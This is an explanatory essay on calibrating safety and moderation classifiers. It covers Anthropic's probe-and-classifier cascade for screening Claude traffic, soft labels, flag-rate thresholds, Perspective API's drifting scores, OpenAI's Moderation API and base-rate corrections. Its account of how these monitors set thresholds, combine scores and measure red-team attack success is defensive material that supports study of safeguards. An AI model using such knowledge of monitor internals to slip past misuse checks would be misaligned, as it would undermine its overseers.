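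The probe screens every exchange (the user's message and the answer so far). If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and averages the two classifiers' logits. In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms, since each one only triggers a second check.

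An earlier version used language models for both stages. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known harmful examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first model cost a third as much to run as the second, but it accounted for 77% of the total cost because it processed all traffic.

### Training the probe

The probe's teacher, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, gave each training exchange a probability of being harmful. These soft labels replaced hard labels based on how the examples were written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write queries for each permitted and forbidden category, and each query's category determined its label. Such a label doesn't depend on a teacher's probability, but it can be wrong if the text doesn't match what the model was asked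 to write.

Each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin in the same way and only one of them turns harmful. With ordinary cross-entropy, the best score for the shared opening is 0.5, which is a calibrated forecast of how the exchange will end. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a low score there because the opening itself is harmless. They therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest:

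w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_u e^(z_u/τ), with τ = 1.

If a one-token opening has a logit of −4 and a one-token harmful part has a logit of 4, the opening gets a weight of about 0.0003. The probe can then score the opening at 0.018 with almost no penalty, although half of such exchanges turn harmful. Early scores are therefore poor forecasts of the outcome by design, even with soft labels.

### What "similar performance" measured

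Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that soft labels and the original hard labels led to "similar performance", but they give no figures for the comparison. Elsewhere in the same experiments, they measure performance by the attack success rate, the share of exchanges that produced a harmful answer without the classifier flagging it at any point. They used about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, who try to get past the safeguards so that Anthropic can fix them. The best probe's rate was about 1.4%.

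Before measuring this, the researchers set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The result therefore describes the classifiers only at that refusal rate. Two probes could let through the same harmful answers at that rate even if one gave probabilities near 0.6 and the other near 0.999. The paper reports no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram, so it doesn't show which labels give better calibrated scores. HarmAug's test of soft labels doesn't show this either.

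The similar result is not very surprising. The variance argument for soft labels applies mainly when examples are scarce, but the probe needed only a quarter of the available exchanges and did not improve with more, so soft labels probably had little noise left to remove. The comparison also changed both the source and the form of the labels, so a better source could have offset a worse form, or the reverse.

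In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) left doubtful cases unlabeled when training a later probe, instead of giving them soft labels. They had a language model divide long conversations into chunks and judge each one by working through a fixed set of policy questions. When the model was unsure of an answer, it asked more specific questions or followed both branches. A chunk got a label only if every path led to the same verdict. The remaining chunks served as context but were excluded from both the training loss and the tests, so the results provide little evidence about borderline content, where calibration matters most.

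### Thresholds set to a target flag rate

To set a threshold for a 0.1% flag rate, an engineer scores a sample of ordinary conversations and picks a value that one score in a thousand exceeds. Suppose the sample has 1,000 conversations and the two highest scores are 0.62 and 0.55. Any threshold between them gives the right rate, and the engineer picks 0.60. The last column of the table shows the result of squaring every score and resetting the threshold to 0.36, the square of 0.60.

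| | Original score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in the sample | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Second highest in the sample | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| New conversation A | 0.70 (flagged) | 0.49 (flagged) |
| New conversation B | 0.58 (passed) | 0.34 (passed) |

As with AUC, only the order of the scores matters. For any strictly increasing function f,

s > threshold exactly when f(s) > f(threshold).

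Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope both preserve the order of a classifier's scores, so recalibrating with either would leave every refusal unchanged, provided the engineer moves the threshold to match. Overconfidence does no harm at this single operating point, but the operator still can't tell what share of the flagged conversations is harmful, or whether 0.1% is a sensible rate given the consequences of each kind of error.

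The change must apply to the final score, because the probe averages its logits over recent tokens and squaring the probabilities before averaging could change the order of the averages. Applying a temperature before averaging would keep the order the same, since it divides every logit by the same number.

A flag rate set this way is only as reliable as the sample. With 10,000 conversations, a 0.1% target depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate on similar traffic could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

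Traffic that differs from the sample can have a very different rate. Anthropic set two of its systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real Claude traffic. Alfano and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed and tried the probe on two sets of harmless material:

| Target on harmless validation conversations | Flagged coding sessions | Flagged security requests |
|---|---|---|
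| At most 1% | 0.09% | 2.00% |
| At most 5% | 0.56% | 5.73% |

This also complicates comparisons between classifiers. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful security requests and Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a classifier, caught 57.6%. But the probe also flagged 2.00% of harmless security requests, while Kimi K3 flagged only 0.13%, so the two detection rates were measured at different false positive rates.

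A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If scientists send 1% of all messages and receive all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% means that 5% of their messages are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on that later model by about 85% to reduce false positives.

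Anthropic still reports detection at a fixed false positive rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful. The 78% therefore measures agreement with that classifier.

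### Averaging the scores of two classifiers

The 2025 system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, each with its own threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations. The system did not combine the two scores, so they did not need to be on the same scale.

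The newer system does combine them. For an escalated exchange, the final score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose the second classifier becomes overconfident after retraining, so that all its logits are three times as large as before:

| | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final score | Inflated classifier logit | New final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange A | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.20 | −3.0 | 0.30 |
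| Exchange B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 4.5 | 2.03 |

At a threshold of 1, the system used to flag A and now flags B. Resetting the threshold can't undo this, because the system now ranks B above A. The classifier alone ranks exchanges in the same order as before, with B above A, so its AUC and its decisions at a given flag rate are unchanged. But its share of the combined weight has risen from 45% to 71%, since 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 and 1.35 / (1.35 + 0.55) = 0.71.

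A constant error is less serious. If the retrained classifier adds 2 to every logit, every final score rises by 0.9, and raising the threshold by the same amount restores the old decisions. Only errors that stretch or compress the logits change the order of the final scores.

An engineer can correct for the stretch by changing the weights. In the example, weights of 0.79 for the probe and 0.21 for the classifier would restore the original order. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair of classifiers in their experiments to minimize the attack success rate, which would compensate for a constant difference in scale. They did this on the test set, so the reported rates are probably somewhat too low. Equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and the external classifier, but they may not suit later models, because each new Claude model needs a new probe, whose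 logits may be larger or smaller. Training labels could also affect the scale, and in these experiments the probe learned from soft labels while the external classifiers learned from hard ones.

Averaging the logits of two calibrated classifiers may not give a calibrated score. Suppose half of all escalated exchanges are harmful, and two classifiers with independent evidence each give an exchange a 0.9 probability of being harmful. Each gives odds of 9 to 1, so the correct combined odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988, but averaging the logits gives 0.9. The probe and the external classifier are not fully independent, but their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, which is why combining them helped so much. An engineer could get a calibrated score by fitting a logistic regression of observed labels on the two logits, which sets both weights and an offset.

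*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, avoids the problem of scale by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. A language model decides the requests in between without using the probe's score. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either model alone, though the error bars were wide. In that weighting, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

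Routing by thresholds requires only that the probe rank cases well, but it discards the probe's scores for the cases it passes on. Combining those scores with the second model's output can improve results. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a probe combined with a small fine-tuned language model did better than either alone, even though the language model performed worse than the probe.

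### Cost and refusals

The table compares four systems from Cunningham and colleagues. Compute is the extra computation for the safeguards, with the 2025 design set to 100.

| System | Compute | Refused production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
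| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% more compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The original 2025 system added far more, increasing the compute needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.7%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, a net increase of about 19 refusals. Those classifiers guarded an older model and used a different constitution. Anthropic also rebuilt the 2025 design for the new comparison, and the rebuilt version refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system's rate of 0.050% is about a third lower than that. The two intermediate systems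 refused less than the final one.

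## Perspective API and labels made from rater disagreement

Human raters are an older source of soft labels for moderation than the teacher models Anthropic and Meta used. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had crowd workers rate about two million comments that readers had left on some 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. In the resulting dataset, Civil Comments, each comment's label is the share of raters who called it toxic, so a comment that seven out of ten raters call toxic gets 0.7. According to TensorFlow's description of the data, raters did not see the earlier comment in the conversation.

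Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, a free service that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. Three to ten people rated each training comment, according to *Google*, a copy of the documentation from the software vendor ModsysML. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. In an example from the documentation, which a user quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic.

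### The share of readers and the chance of breaking a rule

Perspective's score estimates the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, not the probability that the comment breaks a rule. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Suppose 80% of readers would find "You are an idiot" toxic. That share is the same whether the comment appears on a forum that bans all insults, which would certainly remove it, or on one that bans only threats, which would certainly allow it.

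The two numbers differ even when the rule depends on readers' own judgment. Suppose a platform removes a comment if most members of a randomly chosen panel find it toxic. The table shows the probability of removal.

| Share of all readers who find it toxic | Panel of three | Panel of five | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |

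If a comment offends 70% of readers, the correct predicted probability is 0.70 that one randomly chosen reader will be offended and 0.84 that a majority of five will be.

The share also depends on who the raters are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. The share depends on the raters' instructions too. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that raters could call a comment toxic if it either was rude or might drive people away, whereas the public definition requires both.

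With few raters, the label is also a noisy estimate of the share of readers who find a comment toxic. If that share is 70%, the label has a standard deviation of 0.26 with three raters and 0.14 with ten.

### Testing Perspective's scores

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) tested whether Perspective's scores could be read as probabilities. They collected tweets directed at candidates in the 2017 British election and picked 1,000 spread evenly over the range of scores. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet using Jigsaw's definition, without seeing the scores.

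Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899 against the majority vote, but its scores were far too high. Only about 20% of tweets scored near 0.7 were toxic by majority vote. Majority voting can't explain this gap, because if 70% of readers found such a tweet toxic, a majority of five raters would label it toxic 84% of the time.

The strictest annotator called 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, and the most lenient called only 12 toxic. Since the mean Perspective score was about 0.5 by design, Perspective overstated toxicity on this sample by about 40 percentage points or more, whichever annotator's labels are used.

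Recalibration on 80% of the tweets lowered the Brier score on the rest from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of this improvement comes just from lowering the predicted scores, since a classifier that always returned 0 would have a Brier score of at most about 0.10 against any one annotator's labels.

One possible cause is that Jigsaw normalises scores after training. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, report that it does this using a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. They conclude that a score does not correspond to agreement among raters, which contradicts the "eight out of ten people" explanation in the documentation. The two accounts may describe different stages, since Jigsaw trains the model on shares of raters and normalisation then changes the scale.

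If a score of 0.7 is correct when half of all comments are toxic, the score should be about 0.21 when a tenth of them are. Vidgen and colleagues found a similar figure, but the share of toxic tweets in their full collection is unknown, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Silent updates and the end of the service

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the score range.

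When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences again in February 2023, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter of the score range. The number of prompts (the opening parts of the sentences) that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives 49%. The two sets of scores cannot both match the share of readers who find the texts toxic, unless readers had become much more tolerant in under three years.

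The updates also changed published comparisons. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, ranked 37 language models by how often Perspective scored their answers as toxic, but Perspective had scored the answers at different times. Rescoring all the answers with one version changed the results of 13 models and produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd as its share of toxic answers fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

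Any recalibration is also specific to one version of a model. Vidgen and colleagues' correction applies only to the version of Perspective that scored their tweets, and users could not tell when that version had been replaced.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and also found that some researchers trained models on its scores and then used Perspective again to evaluate them. As with a distilled student that agrees with its teacher, a good result shows that the model has learned Perspective's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

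Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with it on those texts. After the closure, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new texts or check old results.

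### Why soft labels from people help some models and hurt others

Perspective's training labels preserve rater disagreement, whereas many datasets keep only the majority vote. In several recent experiments, researchers trained the same model on both kinds of label and got conflicting results for calibration.

*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) uses GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments each labeled by three to five people using 28 emotion categories. The researchers trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, RoBERTa. Training on the votes instead of the majority label raised the ECE, measured against the majority label, from 0.061 to 0.085. The ECE also rose for two common variants, one of which averages five such layers. It fell from 0.248 to 0.193 for the paper's own method, which averages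 30 sampled versions of the layer.

Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, found that soft labels greatly improved calibration on a very different task, sorting photographs of medieval Hebrew manuscripts into 14 types of script. The soft labels came from one expert's grades of how closely each manuscript resembled various styles, so they reflect one person's view of mixed cases rather than a vote. On small patches of pages from manuscripts not used in training, soft labels cut the ECE from 0.444 to between 0.209 and 0.298, depending on the loss function. The test labels were again single classes.

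These results are consistent once we account for whether each model was overconfident to begin with. The best temperature for a model trained on hard labels shows this. A value above 1 means its probabilities were too extreme, and a value below 1 means they were not extreme enough.

| Model | Best temperature after hard-label training | ECE, hard labels | ECE, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, single final layer | 0.79 | 0.061 | 0.085 |
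| Emotions, paper's own method | 2.75 | 0.248 | 0.193 |
| Hebrew scripts, patches | 3.8 to 5.4 | 0.444 | 0.209 to 0.298 |

Soft labels generally make a model less confident, which helps if it was overconfident and hurts if it was already too cautious. The distillation experiments on images showed the same pattern when researchers softened a teacher's labels. (Inoshita and Ueno blame their method's high ECE on probabilities spread widely over the emotions, but a best temperature well above 1 suggests that the probabilities were too concentrated.)

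The Hebrew study also shows that a model's confidence can be lowered without an expert's labels. Label smoothing reduced the ECE on patches to 0.269, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.064, far below that of any soft-label model. The expert's labels added information about which scripts resemble each other, and only the models trained on those labels came substantially closer to the expert's own grades.

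The ranking of methods changed when Naryzhnyi and colleagues averaged the predictions over whole pages. Soft labels lowered the ECE from 0.163 to between 0.052 and 0.094. The temperature fitted on patches left it at 0.158 because the averaged predictions were underconfident. Fitting a temperature to the page averages gave no significant improvement either, with an ECE of 0.163. A moderation system that averages scores over the parts of a long conversation could have the same problem, so its engineers should check calibration on the averaged scores.

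### The part played by the test label

Testing against majority labels puts soft-label training at a disadvantage, because a model that correctly predicts a split vote looks underconfident. In Kohli's experiment on sentence pairs, this disadvantage was enough to change whether training on soft labels or majority labels scored better.

But the test label does not explain all of the loss on GoEmotions. Inoshita and Ueno also measured how far each model's predictions were from the raters' votes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The three standard methods scored 0.516 to 0.524 with majority labels and 0.528 to 0.538 with soft labels, so soft labels made these models slightly worse even at predicting the votes they had trained on. Sharpening the soft-label models' predictions with temperatures of about 0.7 lowered the divergence to between 0.470 and 0.482. Their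 confidence was therefore too low whether measured against the test label or the raters' votes.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues got the opposite result on three other datasets in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2026). They trained small networks on fixed representations of the texts or images, choosing the training settings separately for each kind of label. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes and the predictions, averaged over ten training runs.

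| Dataset | Raters per item | Majority labels | Soft labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| Ambiguous photographs from CIFAR-10H | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but the average calculated from its own figures is about 20%. Soft labels also raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% but made no clear difference on the other two datasets.

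Choosing settings separately for each kind of label may explain why these models benefited and the ones trained on GoEmotions did not. Inoshita and Ueno trained their standard methods with the same settings for both kinds. Singh and colleagues report no ECE, so their results can't be compared directly with the GoEmotions or Hebrew figures. Of these tasks, politeness is the closest to moderation.

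### Temperatures fitted to majority labels

Engineers who recalibrate a classifier usually have only majority labels, and fitting to those can leave it too confident as a predictor of how people will vote. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured this on three image networks and on three language models, each tested on two parts of ChaosNLI, for nine combinations in total. For each combination, Dogah fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the votes, then compared their Brier scores against the votes.

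The temperature fitted to votes was always higher, by 1.26 to 3.48 times, and always gave a better Brier score. The average improvement was 0.003 for photographs of everyday objects, where people seldom disagree, and 0.079 for sentence pairs. The largest improvement was 0.134, from 0.302 to 0.169.

The gap for sentence pairs probably overstates the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the temperature for votes on half of the test set, but the temperature for majority labels on a separate validation set. In five of the six language combinations, the temperature fitted to votes also gave a lower ECE against the majority labels (0.041 compared with 0.241 in one case). A temperature fitted to majority labels on similar data should have done well on that measure, so much of the gap may come from a difference between the two sets. ChaosNLI consists of sentence pairs on which people often disagree.

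The artificial example by Tao and colleagues, described earlier, isolates the effect of the labels better. In that example, too, a temperature fitted to majority labels worsened calibration against the annotators' split. An engineer who wants scores that predict people's votes should fit the temperature to individual votes on messages like those the classifier will score.

### A teacher's doubt and people's disagreement

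Collecting several votes per message is expensive, so developers may use a teacher model's probabilities in place of the spread of human opinion. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* tested this substitution on images of handwritten digits. In one of its datasets, a generative model had blended pairs of digits to make deliberately ambiguous images, and an existing digit classifier had supplied the soft labels. For the study, 480 people relabeled these images and a set of ordinary digits, with an average of six people per image.

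People's most common answer differed from the classifier's on about a third of the ambiguous images. The researchers then trained small networks on three kinds of label. The table shows one network's results on the images that people disagreed about.

| Trained on | Matches the classifier's top answer | Matches people's top answer | Divergence from people's soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 88.0% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
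| People's majority label | 56.8% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| People's soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

The network trained on the classifier's labels scored very well against those labels but did worst against people's labels. The last two rows use the same top answers for training, so the drop in divergence from 0.91 to 0.48 must come from the extra information in the spread of votes. On images where everyone agreed, this network's accuracy was 92.5% with majority labels and 96.5% with soft labels, but its divergence hardly changed.

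The experiment also compared the networks' confidence on each ambiguous image with the share of people who were unsure about it. In a network with two hidden layers, the correlation was −0.72 after training on people's soft labels, −0.38 after training on their majority labels and only −0.10 after training on the classifier's probabilities. The teacher was a simple digit classifier, but a large language model might predict people's doubts about a message much better.

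*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared several measures of model uncertainty with annotator disagreement, using 29 models. The measures correlated with disagreement, but the relationship was neither linear nor monotonic, so higher uncertainty did not always go with more disagreement. If a teacher model behaves this way, temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot turn its uncertainty into a reliable estimate of disagreement, because both preserve the order of its scores.

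A perfectly calibrated teacher would not solve this problem either. Suppose it gives 100 messages a score of 0.7. In one case, each message offends 70% of readers. In another, 70 of the messages offend everyone and 30 offend no one, but the teacher can't tell which are which. If one person rates each message, about 70 will get the label "toxic" in both cases, so the scores look equally well calibrated.

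Perspective's documentation mixes these two meanings. It says that a score of 0.9 means nine out of ten people would find the comment toxic, but that scores between 0.3 and 0.7 belong to "comments about which the model is uncertain". Under the first meaning, a score of 0.5 can be a confident prediction that readers will split evenly.

The difference matters when a system sends such messages to a human moderator. Any moderator can settle the question in the second case, but in the first the outcome depends on which moderator gets the message, so the platform needs a clearer rule more than another opinion. A second rating per message is enough to distinguish the two cases, since two randomly chosen raters would disagree on about 42 of the 100 messages in the first case and on none in the second.

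## Thresholds, base rates and error reporting in moderation systems

Developers who have to replace Perspective API may turn to OpenAI's Moderation API, which is also free. It scores text or images from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, and returns a yes-or-no "flagged" verdict. OpenAI doesn't mention soft labels in its description of the training data. Like users of a distilled classifier, the API's users still have to decide what a score of 0.9 means before they can act on it.

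### OpenAI's changing account of its scores

OpenAI used to tell developers in its documentation that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to a user who quotes it in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. In September 2024 OpenAI released a new model, built on GPT-4o, and advertised "calibrated scores". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says that the scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies, and that they will be more consistent across future models.

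The announcement compares the new model with the old one on AUPRC, which measures ranking, and gives no calibration figure. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2, 2026) also reports only AUPRC, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The claim of calibration may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it from these documents.

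OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, is more cautious than the announcement. It describes the scores as the model's "confidence" and tells developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation*, the documentation for a software library, still advertises "calibrated scores".

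OpenAI does not publish the thresholds it uses to flag content. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which isn't. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports an image flagged for violence at 0.35. If both results came from the same version of the model, the threshold is at most 0.35 for violence and above 0.37 for graphic violence. The developer asked whether to allow flagged images that score below 0.5. The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for the developer's users, which OpenAI cannot know.

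A score of 0 can mean that the model did not assess the input for that category. Several categories, including sexual content involving minors, don't support images, and OpenAI says the model returns 0 for them when a developer sends an image without text. Developers can identify these missing values from a separate field in the response, which lists the input types that each score covers.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

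Suppose an item has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake if it is harmless, and allowing it is a mistake if it is harmful. With a cost c_block for a wrong block and c_miss for a miss, the expected costs are

blocking: (1 − p) · c_block

allowing: p · c_miss.

Blocking is cheaper when

p > c_block / (c_block + c_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Among ten items at exactly 0.1, one is harmful on average. Blocking all ten causes nine wrong blocks and allowing all ten causes one miss, so the two choices are equally bad.

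The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong flag, so an operator doesn't have to measure the harm of either error separately. This ratio will usually differ between categories, since a missed threat is worse than a missed insult. The developer's proposed cutoff of 0.5 would be right if both errors were equally bad. If OpenAI's scores are calibrated and its thresholds follow this rule, flagging violence at 0.35 implies that a miss is at least about 1.9 times as bad as a wrong flag.

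The formula requires p to be a true probability. Suppose a classifier overstates the odds of harm by a factor of three. An item that scores 0.1 then has a true probability of 0.036, but a threshold of 0.1 still blocks it. The operator set the threshold for a cost ratio of 9 but gets decisions appropriate for a ratio of 27.

Many developers choose thresholds without saying how they weigh false positives against false negatives. *FlexGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard that scores risk from 0 to 100, offers two methods. One uses preset thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. The other tries every threshold on a small labelled set and keeps the one with the highest F1.

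Choosing a threshold by F1 also sets the relative weight of misses and wrong blocks, without the operator choosing it. F1 equals twice the number of harmful items caught, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is above F1/2. At an F1 of 0.8, the threshold is therefore 0.4, which suits an operator for whom a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong block.

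### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train and test classifiers on data in which about half the items are harmful, while harm may make up 1% of live traffic or less. Odds make the correction simple. If π₀ is the base rate at which the scores are calibrated and π₁ the base rate in live traffic, then

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate of harmful items is π₀ = 0.5 in training and π₁ = 0.01 in deployment, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the system should allow the item.

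| Live base rate | Probability for a score of 0.9 | Score that corresponds to a probability of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.991 |

When the base rate changes, an operator can adjust either the scores or the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adjusts the score for the new base rate and compares it with a fixed threshold. This is easier to maintain when the base rate keeps changing, because the threshold depends only on how the operator weighs false positives against false negatives.

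The base rate can also change which classifier is best. The next table uses error rates that Hu measured on a test set in which half the examples were harmful, on the assumption that these rates stay the same in live traffic. A miss has a weight of 9 and a wrong block has a weight of 1.

| Moderator | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Cost per 1,000 items, half harmful | Cost per 1,000 items, 1% harmful |
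|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 474 | 276 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 2,484 | 146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 1,149 | 79 |
| No moderation | 0% | 100% | 4,500 | 90 |

Gemma has by far the lowest loss from errors on the balanced data, but at a base rate of 1% its loss is three times that of no moderation. These figures use each model's default verdicts, so adjusting the thresholds would reduce the losses. ECE would have been a poor guide for choosing between the models, because OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five Hu ranked but missed more than half of the harmful items.

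### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful items has changed, and that harmful and harmless items each look as they did in the calibration data. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a changed base rate as one of several possible causes of miscalibration and tests whether the observed errors fit it. Moderators have good reason to do the same.

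Ordinary harmless messages are easier to classify than benchmark items like those in OR-Bench, which are designed to look harmful. Suppose live harmless messages score around 0.9 a tenth as often as harmless benchmark items. The corrected odds of harm are then ten times as high, and the probability that an item scoring 0.9 is harmful is 0.48 instead of 0.083. An operator who trusted the formula would allow items at that score even though nearly half of them are harmful. A news event could cause the opposite error by filling the platform with harmless posts about violence.

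The correction also requires the original base rate. For a student trained on soft labels with no class weights in the loss, this is roughly the average of the soft labels. For a commercial service, it is often unknown. OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes using active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples people label, to capture rare events. The 2026 developer document also mentions active learning and synthetic examples. The training mix is therefore unlikely to match any customer's traffic, and OpenAI doesn't publish the base rate at which it calibrated the scores.

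*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests a way around both gaps. If the original base rate is unknown, it substitutes the one with which the model's own probabilities are consistent. It then estimates the live base rate from unlabelled items by expectation–maximization:

1. The engineer starts with a guess at the live base rate and corrects every score for it.
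2. The average of the corrected scores becomes the next guess.
3. The engineer repeats the correction until the guess stops changing.

In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, the estimate got worse as calibration got worse, especially when the scores were underconfident, but it was still much closer to the true base rate than with no correction. The method can't correct a score of exactly 0, because zero odds stay zero when multiplied. If an operator can label some live messages, Platt scaling is simpler. Changing the base rate adds a constant to every logit (−4.6 in the example above), and Platt scaling estimates that constant directly from the labelled messages, along with any error in the slope.

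### Thresholds tested against a risk budget

In October 2026, *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) made it clearer how badly things can go when operators take scores at face value. It tested models that return a probability for each possible decision. The system had to keep the share of harmful items among those it allowed within a budget, such as 15%. If the scores were calibrated, an operator could set the threshold equal to the budget, because every allowed item would have a probability of harm below 15%, and so would the average.

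The evaluation covered 47 combinations of model and dataset, with six budgets for each. The datasets covered moderation, other safety checks and document search. The rule allowed at least one test item in 250 of these settings, and in 42% of those it exceeded the budget, by as much as 73 percentage points.

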